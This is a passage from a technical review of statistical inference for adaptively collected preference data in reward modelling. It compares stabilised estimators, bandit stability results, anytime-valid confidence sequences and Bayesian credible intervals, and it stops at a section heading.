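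Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the reference probabilities in advance, as close as possible to those the query rule will use. For a reward model, one could take the reference probabilities r from a pilot and limit the factor by which the later rule's probabilities can differ from them. Grouping the queries into a few types also helps. If the rule chooses type 1 with probability 0.9 for half of the queries and 0.1 for the other half, the weighted estimate of θ₁ keeps 80% of the information.

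### Weights that need no query probabilities

Ying, Khamaru and Zhang (2023), in *Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations*, avoid query probabilities altogether, but their theory covers linear regression, y_i = θ′x_i + e_i, and not logistic regression. They estimate θ by solving

Σ w_i (y_i − x_i′θ̂) = 0,

where w_i is a vector that depends only on the past and on x_i. Substituting for y_i gives

(Σ w_i x_i′)(θ̂ − θ) = Σ w_i e_i.

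The right-hand side is a sum of martingale differences. It becomes normal if no single weight dominates and Σ w_i w_i′ tends to the identity matrix. The stability condition now applies to the weights, which the analyst chooses, instead of the queries.

Suppose there is a single query type whose feature is always 1, and let s be the number of answers so far plus a starting constant s₀. She can set the next weight to f(s/s₀)/√s₀, where f is a decreasing function and the area under f² from 1 to infinity is 1. If s_n is the final value of s, the sum of squared weights is roughly the area under f² from 1 to s_n/s₀, so it approaches 1 however many answers the type ends up with. Least squares would give every answer the same weight, 1/√s_n in this scaling, which she can't compute until all the data are in.

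The area approaches 1 slowly. With Ying and colleagues' function, it is 0.53 when s_n is 10 times s₀ and 0.68 when s_n is 1,000 times s₀. This is still much better than least squares, whose information differs by a factor of 100 between those two cases. In the practical version of the interval, the standard error includes the square root of the observed sum of squared weights, so the analyst does not have to assume that the sum has reached 1.

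In a simulation with 20 features and an ε-greedy rule, the repair's nominal 90% regions covered the truth in 91.0% of 1,000 repetitions, compared with 88.1% for least squares. Judging by volume, their axes were 54% longer on average than those of least squares, a large increase for removing a shortfall of about two percentage points. An older method, W-decorrelation, which corrects least squares with a weighted sum of residuals, had 87.0% coverage and axes about four times as long as those of least squares.

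Ying and colleagues do not extend their method to generalized linear models, and leave that problem open. A developer can still use the method for repeated comparisons of one fixed pair, because the win rate is a simple mean. She can compute an interval for the win rate and convert its endpoints to log-odds. A reward model whose features are shared among many queries would need new theory.

### Dividing by the variance that occurred

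Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, argues that stabilising weights are unnecessary. The target is the average difference in outcome between two treatments, such as the difference in win rate between two responses to the same prompts. Each observation gives an estimate of that difference. The estimate is a prediction from a model fitted only to past data, plus the prediction error divided by the probability of the treatment chosen. The estimates minus the true difference are martingale differences. Saco divides their sum by the square root of the sum of their squares and concludes that the result tends to N(0, 1), even if the variance does not converge.

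The proof relies on a general limit theorem that requires the total conditional variance to go to infinity, the sum of squares to stay close to it, and no single term to dominate. The developer's 800-query rule meets all three conditions when she scales up its batches. With θ₁ = 0, every squared type 1 score term is exactly 1/4, so the sum of squares equals the conditional variance. The interval still misses the true value 8.3% of the time, so the general theorem can't be correct as printed.

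Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, give a version with the missing condition. The terms must have mean close to zero conditional on both the past and some quantity that approximates the total variance. Roughly, the variance must carry little information about the outcomes. Their example is a rule that explores two equally good arms for a while and then mostly uses the apparent winner. An arm's average, divided by its standard error, has a normal limit if the exploration phase has length T^α with α < 1, but not if exploration takes up half the data.

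Saco's simulations do not test the difficult case. In the design with a random variance, the first 50 observations determine whether the later treatment probability is 0.8 or 0.2, and the estimate excludes them. Coverage was between 94.6% and 95.9%, as expected from the second stage of a pilot design. In another design the probabilities kept adapting, and coverage was still between 93.9% and 95.8%, so the method may often work in practice.

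The same design shows why developers should record query probabilities when they collect the data. When Saco analysed the ε-greedy version as if every probability had been 0.5, coverage fell to 43% with 250 observations and to 0.5% with 1,000.

### Query rules that are stable by design

The usual interval survives a short pilot followed by a much longer frozen design, as in the two-stage design of Flournoy, May and Tommasi. It can also survive a rule that never stops adapting, if the rule is stable. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, prove this for UCB when it makes one choice at a time. Suppose each arm is a new response that annotators compare with a fixed reference. After n_a comparisons of response a, the rule computes

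(average win rate of a) + √(2 log T / n_a),

where T is the planned total, and next picks the response with the highest value. If one response gets ahead, its bonus shrinks and the others catch up, so by the end all the values are nearly equal. The noise in the averages is small compared with the bonuses. Ignoring it, a response whose win rate is Δ below the best satisfies

√(2 log T / n_a) = √(2 log T / n*) + Δ,

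where n* is the number of comparisons for the best response and the counts have to add up to T. The solution is not random. Khamaru and Zhang prove that the actual counts, divided by these predicted ones, tend to 1 in probability, which gives each response's average a normal limit. The gaps may shrink as T grows, so the result covers near-ties. For T = 10,000 and two responses, the formula predicts 5,000 comparisons each if they are tied. If their win rates differ by 0.1, it predicts about 9,120 and 880.

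This is compatible with UCB's failure in large batches. After a first batch split evenly between the two options, their bonuses are nearly equal, so noise determines which option the rule favours, and the rule cannot rebalance until the second batch is over. This is a limitation for preference data, because developers usually collect answers in batches.

Convergence is also slow. By a rough calculation, a chance fluctuation of one standard deviation still changes an even split of 10,000 comparisons to about 5,800 and 4,200. The relative shift shrinks only as 1/√(log T), so halving it would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons. Even so, Khamaru and Zhang found that the standardised average was close to normal under UCB in 5,000 simulated repetitions with two equal arms.

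UCB1, a common variant, is also stable, according to *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024). Other variants need their own analysis. *Allocation Stability and Wald Inference under Variance-Aware UCB* (2024) examines when the counts settle under rules that estimate a separate variance for each arm, and whether the usual interval requires the counts to settle.

*Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) makes Thompson sampling stable by inflating the posterior variance by a logarithmic factor. With two arms and equal sample sizes, the ordinary rule picks arm 1 with probability of about Φ(Z), where Z is the standardised difference between the averages. When the arms are tied, Z stays random, and so does this probability. Inflating the variance by a factor γ changes the probability to Φ(Z/√γ), which tends to 1/2 as γ grows. If Z is 1.96 and γ is 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000, the probability falls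 from 0.975 to 0.74. The modified rule uses inferior arms more often, but the total loss in outcomes grows only by a logarithmic factor. In simulations with tied arms, the change restored the coverage that ordinary Thompson sampling had lost.

These bandit results treat every response as a separate arm. They do not cover a reward model that shares features among responses.

### The closest result for preference data

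Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a normal limit for adaptive comparisons in a Bradley-Terry model with features (*Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*). They compare a fixed set of language models. Each prompt arrives with a feature vector X, each model i has an unknown vector θ_i, and the log-odds that model j beats model i are X′(θ_j − θ_i). This is a linear reward model whose parameter vector stacks all the θ_i.

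Lu and colleagues use a query rule with two stages. The first makes ε-greedy choices, which mix random pairs with pairs that include the apparent best model for the prompt. The second, exploitation, always includes the apparent best model in the pair. This keeps down the average regret, which is the shortfall in reward compared with always choosing the best model for each prompt. They show that the average regret is of order 1/√T after T rounds, and that estimates computed from the dependent answers in both stages are asymptotically normal.

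The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, unaffected by earlier answers. Given the prompt and the pair, each answer must also be independent of the past. Fresh prompts are probably much of the reason the result holds. If two models have different vectors, they are nearly tied on only a small share of prompts, so a small error in the estimates changes few choices and the mix of queries can settle. This reasoning does not apply to two identical models, which would tie on every prompt.

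In simulations, the method outperformed existing strategies, including UCB methods. Lu and colleagues also used it to rank language models on medical anatomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

The theorem applies better to a service that routes prompts to a fixed set of models than to online RLHF, where the model being compared keeps changing.

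## Confidence sets that hold under any query rule

Stabilising weights and stable query rules restore a normal limit but restrict how the developer can choose her queries. Many bandit researchers instead give up the normal limit and use inequalities that hold exactly at every sample size, under any query rule. From these they build a confidence sequence, a series of confidence sets with one after each answer. With probability at least 95%, every set in the series contains the true θ.

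### A likelihood ratio with mean one

Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, revive a construction from the early 1970s. Before answer i arrives, the developer computes an estimate θ̂_(i−1) from the earlier answers. Any estimate will do, as long as it doesn't use answer i. After n answers she computes, for each candidate θ,

Q_n(θ) = Π p(y_i | x_i, θ̂_(i−1)) / p(y_i | x_i, θ),

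where p(y | x, θ) is the Bradley-Terry probability of answer y to query x. Q_n(θ) is large if the running estimates have predicted the answers much better than θ. The confidence set consists of every θ with Q_n(θ) ≤ 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

At the true value θ₀, the mean of factor i, given the past and the query x_i, is

Σ_y p(y | x_i, θ₀) · p(y | x_i, θ̂_(i−1)) / p(y | x_i, θ₀) = Σ_y p(y | x_i, θ̂_(i−1)) = 1.

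Q_n(θ₀) is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the data so far, is its current value. It starts at 1 and is never negative. The calculation works for every x_i, so it holds however the developer picked the query. The information does not have to converge, and the MLE does not have to exist.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, completes the argument. A nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. To prove this, we stop the martingale when it first reaches 1/α, or at answer n if it hasn't reached it by then. The stopping time is bounded, so the stopped value still has mean 1. That value is at least 1/α if the martingale reached 1/α and at least 0 otherwise, so 1 ≥ P(reached)/α. This holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit. For example, someone who starts with $1 and makes only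 fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20.

So with probability at least 95%, every set contains θ₀. This guarantee holds whenever the developer chooses to stop, even if she stops as soon as the set excludes zero, and it also covers decisions like the one in the 800-query rule.

In the comparison where A won 220 of 400 answers, the running estimate of A's win rate can be (wins so far + 1)/(answers so far + 2). The set then contains every win rate p for which the binomial probability of exactly 220 wins is at least 0.05/401. The corresponding interval for the reward gap is −0.14 to 0.54, about 1.7 times as wide as the usual interval of 0.004 to 0.398. If A kept winning 55% of the time, this interval would first exclude zero after about 1,270 answers, compared with about 385 for the usual interval.

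The usual interval contains roughly the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.9 of the maximum, while the new set is wider because it allows a drop of 5.8. Of this, 3.0 is log(1/α), which makes the set valid at all times at once. The other 2.8 is the log-likelihood that the running estimates lost relative to the final MLE as data accumulated, so better predictions give smaller sets. Emmenegger and colleagues use regularised maximum likelihood for the running estimates and prove that the resulting sets are nearly as small as possible in the worst case. They also raise each factor to a power between 0 and 1, which the developer sets before seeing the answer, so that poor early predictions count for less. The mean of each factor is then at most 1, so Ville's inequality still applies.

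### Ellipsoids for many features

With many features, an ellipsoid is easier to use than a general likelihood set. The standard ellipsoid comes from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011). The paper studies linear regression, y_i = θ′x_i + e_i, where the noise e_i has mean zero given the past and tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation R. It points out that several earlier authors made mistakes by overlooking the dependence between queries and past answers.

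A companion version, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), gives the proof in full. Take R = 1, let S_n = Σ e_i x_i, and let V_n = λI + Σ x_i x_i′, where λ > 0 is a regularisation constant. For any fixed vector u, the quantity

exp( u′S_n − ½ Σ (u′x_i)² )

is a product of factors whose mean, given the past, is at most 1. Averaging it over normally distributed u with mean zero and variance I/λ preserves this property and gives

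√( det(λI) / det V_n ) · exp( ½ S_n′ V_n^(−1) S_n ).

By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − α, the following holds for every n:

S_n′ V_n^(−1) S_n ≤ 2 log(1/α) + log( det V_n / det(λI) ).

This bound is self-normalised because the matrix that scales S_n comes from the same queries as S_n. It gives a confidence ellipsoid centred on the regularised least-squares estimate. The ellipsoid's radius in the V_n norm is R times the square root of the right-hand side, plus √λ B, where B is a known bound on the length of θ₀.

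Suppose there are d = 10 features and n = 10,000 answers, no feature difference is longer than 1, R = λ = 1, and α = 0.05. The determinant term is at most d log(1 + n/d), or 69, and 2 log(1/α) is 6, so the radius is at most about √75 plus B. For a fixed list of queries, normal theory gives a squared radius of 18.3, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. The ellipsoid that holds under any query rule is about twice as wide in every direction before adding B, and 2.3 times as wide with B = 1. A cruder formula in the same paper replaces 75 with 122.

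Both ellipsoids cover all reward gaps at once. The comparison is less favourable if the developer wants only one gap, which she chose in advance. The multiplier then rises from 1.96 to 8.7, so the interval is 4.4 times as wide.

### Near-certain preferences

The self-normalised bound also applies to the logistic score, with R = 1/2, but the developer has to convert an error in the score into an error in θ. The simplest way, as in the earlier consistency bound, is to divide by the smallest slope of the logistic function over all allowed queries and values of θ. The reciprocal of this slope, κ, is 4 if every comparison is even, 11 if one response might win 90% of the time, 101 at 99% and about 1,000 at 99.9%. A developer who allows for 99% preferences therefore gets a set about 25 times as wide as one who assumes near-ties, even if all her queries turn out to be close.

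Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, show that κ grows exponentially with the largest reward gap. They remove κ from the score bound by scaling the score with the information p(1 − p)xx′ of the queries asked. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and their suggested regularisation, the bound on the scaled score is about 8.2, close to the 8.7 of the linear case, and near-certain preferences do not increase it. However, converting the score bound into a confidence set for θ still introduces factors that depend on B.

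Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, reduce this dependence by going back to likelihood ratios. Their method amounts to averaging the likelihood over all θ in a ball of radius B, where the likelihood-ratio set above uses running estimates. The average, divided by the likelihood at θ₀, is again a martingale with mean 1. To bound it from below, shrink the ball towards the MLE θ̂ by a factor c. The shrunken copy takes up a share c^d of the volume, and every point in it is within 2Bc of θ̂. If the log-likelihood changes by at most L per unit of θ, the average is at least c^d · exp(−2BcL) times the likelihood at θ̂. Applying Ville's inequality and choosing c = d/(2BL) gives

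ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀) ≤ log(1/α) + d log(2eBL/d),

with L = (1 + B/2)n for yes-or-no answers. B appears only inside a logarithm. In contrast, *Learning What to Recommend (2026)* still relies on an older set built from Faury and colleagues' inequality. Putting d = 10, n = 10,000 and α = 0.05 into both formulas shows how much this matters. The drop for the older set is in a penalised log-likelihood.

| Set | Allowed drop in log-likelihood, B = 1 | Allowed drop, B = 5 | Approximate width relative to the usual ellipsoid |
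|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ellipsoid, fixed queries | 9.2 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | 93 | 118 | 3.2 to 3.6 |
| Older set, constants from *Learning What to Recommend* | 137 | 992 | 3.9 to 10 |

With unit-length feature differences, B = 1 limits win rates to between 27% and 73%, and B = 5 allows them to reach 99.3%. The developer must know B or an upper bound on it before she starts.

Lee and colleagues also give an ellipsoid based on the same information matrix as the usual interval. It is wider by a further factor of √(1 + B), so for a single reward gap the multiplier of 1.96 becomes 19 with B = 1 and 38 with B = 5. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales (2025)* extends the theory to infinitely many features and reports a similar loss when the sets are restricted to simple ellipsoids. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits (2025)*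 covers choices among more than two options, after an exploration phase that narrows down θ.

### Whether the extra width is avoidable

For a single reward gap, most of the extra width comes from the term d log(1 + n/d). *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) shows that, in general, no proof can remove this term.

Lattimore's construction can be described as a preference problem with two hypotheses. Either every feature is worth nothing, or a worked example is worth 1 and ten other features have unknown random weights. The query rule fixes the other ten features of each query in advance, then adds enough of the worked-example feature, positive or negative, to cancel their estimated value. The predicted average outcome is then zero under both hypotheses, so the outcomes never help to tell them apart. Lattimore proves that the probability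 of each hypothesis stays at exactly 1/2.

The worked-example feature varies from query to query, so the standard error computed from the queries keeps shrinking. With n = 10,000 and λ = 1, even the best possible estimator has a mean squared error about 15 times the squared standard error. The two would be equal for least squares with a fixed list of queries. Changing the estimator therefore cannot solve the problem for this query rule.

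The proof assumes normal noise and continuous time, with a stream of outcomes in place of separate answers. Lattimore supported the discrete case with simulations. In one, with two features and 100,000 observations, the estimates of the first weight clustered around 1 although its true value was 0. In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) credit Khamaru and others with a discrete-time proof for a finite number of features.

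Hu and Simchi-Levi settle a harder discrete case, in which the effective number of features grows with the data and the determinant term can grow like a power of n. They construct a query rule under which the error at one point, chosen in advance, exceeds a constant multiple of the known bound with probability at least 6/11. For fixed queries, the corresponding width grows only logarithmically under suitable conditions. Their result applies to one specially built model and to intervals centred on the regularised least-squares estimate. It remains open whether narrower intervals are possible for the most common models of this kind, those with Matérn or squared exponential kernels.

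These worst-case results show that no narrower set works for every query rule, but a much narrower set may work for a particular rule. Under Chang and Ying's matching rule, for example, the usual interval is asymptotically correct, and a set that holds under any rule is several times wider than necessary.

### Reporting and deciding

Bibaut and Kallus object that exact confidence sequences tend to be "very wide in practice". The sets contain the truth more often than the stated 95% and rarely exclude false values, because they are built to hold at the worst possible stopping time, while the developer used only one. The exception is a developer who stops as soon as the sequence excludes zero. This stopping rule maximizes the chance of wrongly excluding zero, so a well-calibrated sequence is no wider than she needs.

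There are two ways to get narrower intervals. The first replaces the exact inequalities with an approximation by Brownian motion, the continuous-time random walk, and requires coverage only after some minimum number of answers. The resulting sequence of intervals can have almost exactly 95% coverage at all those times simultaneously. The second simulates the actual query rule. For every possible set of win rates, the developer generates many artificial datasets and finds the cutoff that the test statistic exceeds 5% of the time. For the 800-query rule, raising the cutoff from 1.96 to about 2.15 gives 95% coverage at a gap of zero, while the likelihood-ratio set needs a cutoff of about 3.5 after 800 answers. Simulation is practical for a few responses but not for a model with thousands of weights.

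Defenders of the wide sets reply that the sets are meant for making decisions, and much of preference-learning theory does use them this way. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, start from a fixed dataset, so their squared radius is of order κ²(d + log(1/α)), without the log n factor that adaptive queries introduce. They choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over θ in the ellipsoid, and show that this can succeed where maximising the estimated reward fails.

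In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that repeatedly asks about the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain. They prove that the final policy's shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/√T after T queries, whereas choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a shortfall that does not shrink to zero. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) applies Lee and colleagues' confidence set to a recommender that learns from both ratings and comparisons of key terms.

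The reply is strongest for choosing queries, because the pair with the widest interval is the same whether the multiplier is 2 or 19. An overcautious multiplier does matter in pessimistic optimisation. With a multiplier of 19, the lower bound depends mostly on the standard error, so the system will tend to return whichever response most resembles its training data, even if another is probably much better. In practice, developers can keep the shape of the set and tune its size. Miao and colleagues, for instance, penalise responses by their distance from the original model's responses, using a distance of the same form as the standard error of a reward, and show that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective.

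There is less reason to use these sets for reporting a single reward gap, unless the developer cannot describe her query rule or wants to be able to stop at any time. Even then, she has to assume that the preference model is correct. The factors of Q_n(θ₀) have mean 1 because their denominators are the true answer probabilities, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies if no θ gives those probabilities.

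## The Bayesian case that the query rule does not matter

Bayesian statisticians reject the premise behind these wide sets. They argue that a developer with 400 answers should draw conclusions from those answers, not from the answers that other repetitions might have produced. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution for θ before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range with posterior probability 0.95, and in their view it needs no correction for an adaptive query rule.

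### Why the rule cancels

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior π(θ) by the probability of the whole record. As in the likelihood, the probabilities q_i with which the query rule picks its queries do not depend on θ, so they cancel when the analyst normalizes the product. The query rule may use random numbers, as Thompson sampling does, provided they carry no information about θ beyond the record, and it may also determine when to stop.

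Donald Rubin introduced this property, called ignorability, in 1976 for missing data. *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You* (Essick and Farah, 2026) applies it to astronomy, where surveys detect more objects than telescopes can follow up and observers choose among them in ways that are hard to model. The analyst doesn't need to model these choices if the analysis conditions on all the survey data the observers used, including data on objects that nobody followed up. In one simulated catalogue, 56 of 500 objects received follow-up, mostly those with large measured values, and the posterior for the whole population was still centred on the truth. Similarly, a developer fitting a reward model would keep the answers on every pair she stopped asking about.

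### What the 95% refers to

Suppose θ really is a draw from the prior. The developer runs any query rule, obtains a record D, and computes a credible interval C. Given D, the probability that C contains θ is 0.95 by construction. Averaging over all possible records gives

P(θ ∈ C) = E[ P(θ ∈ C | D) ] = 0.95.

This holds for every query rule. The same probability is also the average of the ordinary coverage over the prior:

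∫ coverage(θ) π(θ) dθ = 0.95.

Coverage can therefore be too low at some values of θ if it is too high at others. Under a nearly flat prior, the credible interval is almost the same as the usual interval, so the 800-query rule still misses 8.3% of the time at a gap of zero and 3.3% at a gap of 0.4. Averaged over all gaps, the extra misses near zero and the shortfall around 0.4 cancel, apart from small errors in the normal approximation.

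A more extreme rule has no limit on the number of queries and stops as soon as the credible interval excludes zero. If the true gap is exactly zero, chance fluctuations eventually make the interval exclude zero with probability one, so its coverage is 0%. Coverage averaged over a continuous prior is still 95%, because such a prior assigns probability zero to a gap of exactly zero.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) makes the same distinction for hypothesis tests. Posterior odds are calibrated under any stopping rule, but only on average over a prior that may not fully reflect the analyst's beliefs. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) simulated tests of a mean and checked calibration at particular values of the mean. The posterior odds were somewhat miscalibrated with a fixed sample size and much more so when the experimenter could stop early.

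### A normal posterior around an estimate that is not normal

Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, show that the posterior can approach a normal distribution even when the MLE does not. In linear regression with normal noise of variance σ², the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

−(θ − θ̂)′ [Σ x_i x_i′] (θ − θ̂) / 2σ².

The log-likelihood is exactly quadratic in θ for every record, whatever rule picked the queries. With enough data, the prior is nearly constant where the likelihood is not negligible, so the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred at θ̂ with variance equal to the inverse information.

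The theorem needs a prior that is continuous and positive at the true parameter value, and it needs Lai and Wei's condition for consistency but not the stability condition. A second version covers bandits with yes-or-no outcomes if the number of observations on every arm goes to infinity. Neither version covers a logistic reward model with shared features, but Hjort and Pollard's expansion leads to the same conclusion when the information in every direction grows in proportion to n. According to the statistician Martin Crowder, Heyde and Johnstone had already proved posterior normality for general stochastic processes in 1979.

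The posterior describes uncertainty about θ given one record, whereas the sampling distribution describes how θ̂ varies between records. In the random-walk example, when the true θ is 1, the least-squares estimate is too low in 68% of repetitions, yet the likelihood from any single series is symmetric around θ̂. *Understanding Unit Rooters* (Sims and Uhlig, 1991) uses three-dimensional graphs to show how both can be true.

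Suppose the estimate is 0.95. Estimates tend to be too low when θ = 1, which makes 1 a more plausible value of θ. But estimates are also more precise when θ is larger, which makes an error of 0.05 less plausible. Under a flat prior the two effects offset each other, and the posterior is symmetric around 0.95.

Sims and Uhlig concluded that econometricians should report the usual test statistics and covariance matrices without unit-root corrections, even if they also report corrected p-values. They found that no single prior would justify reading those p-values as probabilities, because the prior would have to change with the sample.

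Du and colleagues are more cautious and warn against assuming that either kind of interval has the right coverage at every parameter value. They simulated two-batch Thompson sampling with 10,000 observations per batch. The 95% credible interval for the difference between two arms had the right coverage except near a tie, where coverage was too high for some differences and too low for others. The posterior was closest to normal at the tie itself, so a normal-looking posterior is no evidence of correct coverage.

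### Bayesian adaptive testing

A prior is useful in adaptive tests because it gives an estimate after the first few answers, when the MLE may not exist. Yang, Wei and Chen (2024), in *On the Consistency of Bayesian Adaptive Testing under the Rasch Model*, state that the posterior mean and median converge to the true ability under any adaptive choice of questions. They assume that abilities and difficulties are bounded and that the prior density is positive and bounded.

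Their proof has a gap. It fixes the entire list of questions and treats the answers as independent given that list. But if a correct answer always leads to a harder question, the list reveals nearly every answer.

The conclusion still holds, because the earlier concavity bound for the MLE does not depend on this step. With one unknown whose feature is always 1, the MLE's typical error is at most of order 1/√n under any query rule with bounded difficulties. The curvature of the log-likelihood also grows in proportion to n, so the posterior concentrates around the MLE at the same rate.

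In simulated tests of 30 questions, the Bayesian method was about as accurate after ten questions as the maximum-information method was after twenty. It did worse for test-takers of extreme ability, which is unlikely under the prior. Yang and colleagues measured squared error, and consistency alone does not imply that a credible interval has the right coverage.

### Preference queries for robots and language models

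In robotics, a preference query often shows a person two possible movements of a robot. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use a linear reward and update the posterior after each answer with no term for the choice of query. Their criterion is mutual information, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior. An equivalent form is

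(entropy of the predicted answer) − (average entropy of the answer if θ were known).

A query scores well if its answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict given θ. The posterior therefore determines the next query, and the cancellation argument justifies leaving that choice out of the update.

However, the argument requires the exact likelihood. To speed up sampling, Biyik and colleagues replace σ(z) with min(1, e^z), where z is the reward gap in favour of the chosen movement. For the two possible answers to a query, these values add up to 1 + e^(−|z|) instead of 1. This sum multiplies the exact likelihood and depends on the query and θ but not on the answer, so merely asking a query pulls the posterior towards values of θ that give the two movements equal reward.

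With 220 wins in 400 comparisons of one pair, the approximate log-likelihood is −180θ for positive θ and 220θ for negative θ. It peaks at zero, and under a flat prior the 95% credible interval runs from −0.013 to 0.017. The exact likelihood gives an interval of roughly 0.004 to 0.398. This discrepancy matters less for choosing among varied robot movements, but it makes the approximate posterior unsuitable for reporting an interval.

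*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It uses a Laplace approximation to the posterior for the reward head, the final layer that turns the network's features into a score. The head has about 512 parameters, few enough to compute the exact matrix of second derivatives. The query rule draws a reward function from the approximate posterior and picks the response that scores highest under it. It then chooses a rival that is either another strong response or one whose chance of winning is very uncertain.

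They tested the method on a language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model in place of human annotators. After 1,400 comparisons, the best of five settings predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences, compared with 56.1% for ordinary RLHF, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9% in a single run. They also measured the error in optimising a standard mathematical test function.

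Cercola and colleagues call the Laplace uncertainties calibrated but did not check their coverage. Predictive accuracy does not measure coverage, because it depends only on which response the fitted model scores higher. Doubling the width of every interval would not change that model's accuracy.

*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) studies experiments that search for the few factors with a real effect. When the paper pooled its simulations, the intervals' coverage was well below their nominal rates. The prior shrank the estimates of weak real effects towards zero, and narrow intervals in particular missed too often. The Bayesian guarantee averages over real and null effects together, so undercoverage among real effects does not contradict it, but these are the effects an experimenter most wants to find.

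### Dependence on the prior

Suppose the developer's prior for a reward gap is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the true gap is 0.6. With 400 queries fixed in advance, the credible interval misses the true gap about 26% of the time, because the prior pulls the interval towards zero. The choice of prior matters more when stopping is adaptive. In the simulations of *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), 95% credible intervals missed exactly 5% of the time at the stopping point if the data matched the prior, and more than 5% if the prior was wrong. The miss rate of confidence sequences was always below 5%.

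The Bayesian reply is that the prior matters less as data accumulate. Du and colleagues proved that average coverage tends to 95% even if the developer's prior differs from the true distribution of gaps, as long as both are continuous and her prior allows for all the gaps that occur. But their theorem assumes that the distribution of gaps stays fixed as the data grow. In late rounds of RLHF, nearly all gaps might be smaller than 0.05. Under the 800-query rule, a flat-prior interval would then miss the true gap between 6.3% and 8.3% of the time, even on average over the true gaps.

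The choice of prior matters more when the developer selects which results to report. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior already conditions on all the data, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity beforehand or because it looked interesting. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes this argument and examines its limits. Suppose the developer compares 100 responses with a reference, all truly tied with it, and reports only the one that looks best. With a flat prior, the interval for that response lies wholly above zero in 92% of repetitions. A prior concentrated near zero would prevent this, and the developer can estimate how concentrated it should be from the spread of the 100 results. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) warns that a very diffuse prior is appropriate only for someone who expects large effects.

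The prior also affects which queries the developer asks. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a posterior based on human demonstrations, which can be misleading about features the demonstrator neglected. A robot that uses this posterior as its prior spends its first queries correcting it. Flattening the prior on the neglected features, and concentrating it near zero on irrelevant ones, improved the reward of the selected movements by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten in simulation. A study with 12 people also found a significant improvement. Both evaluations measured the reward obtained, which does not show whether the intervals were right.

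### Information missing from the record

The q_i cancel only if the record contains everything the rule used that bears on θ. Suppose a colleague collects 100 answers on each pair, gives the developer only the pairs that A won at least 60 times, and deletes the answers. The developer then collects 400 new answers per pair. Even if her normal prior with standard deviation 0.2 was right for the original pairs, it is wrong for the ones she receives, whose average gap is about 0.26. Her credible intervals miss about 8% of the time, nearly always because they are too low. If the colleague had kept the earlier answers, the developer could have fixed the problem by adding them to the likelihood.

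Discarding answers on the same pair is worse. Suppose a data vendor collects three votes at a time on one pair, repeats this until A wins at least two of the three, and delivers only the last batch. A then leads in every delivered batch, whatever the true reward gap. To correct for this, the developer would have to divide the likelihood by the probability of at least two wins, which she can do only if she knows what the vendor did.

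### Laplace intervals from a badly fitted network

A Laplace interval depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood at the fitted model, so errors in that model also affect the interval. In the 400 comparisons, the fitted win probability of 0.55 gives a standard deviation of 0.10. If a flexible network memorised the answers and assigned probability 0.99 to each, the information would be about 4 and the standard deviation 0.50. The same answers would then give an interval five times as wide.

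The interval can also be too narrow, because a Laplace approximation on the last layer treats the features as known. Let H_LL be the block of second derivatives for the last layer, H_BB the block for the other trained weights, and H_LB and H_BL the blocks that link them, all with the sign changed. If the full matrix is positive definite, the last-layer variance that allows for uncertainty in the other weights is

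(H_LL − H_LB H_BB^(−1) H_BL)^(−1),

which is at least as large as H_LL^(−1) in every direction. In the language-model experiment, Cercola and colleagues trained about 6 million parameters but computed uncertainty for only about 512.

Developers can test for both errors by simulation. They draw a reward function from the prior, generate artificial answers, run the actual query rule, including its refitting, and count how often the interval contains the true gap. Repeating this at fixed values of the gap, such as zero for an exact tie, shows where coverage falls short. Each repetition takes little compute if the features are frozen, but requires a full series of training runs if the network itself learns from the answers.

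## Whether the query rules in use let the averaged information settle

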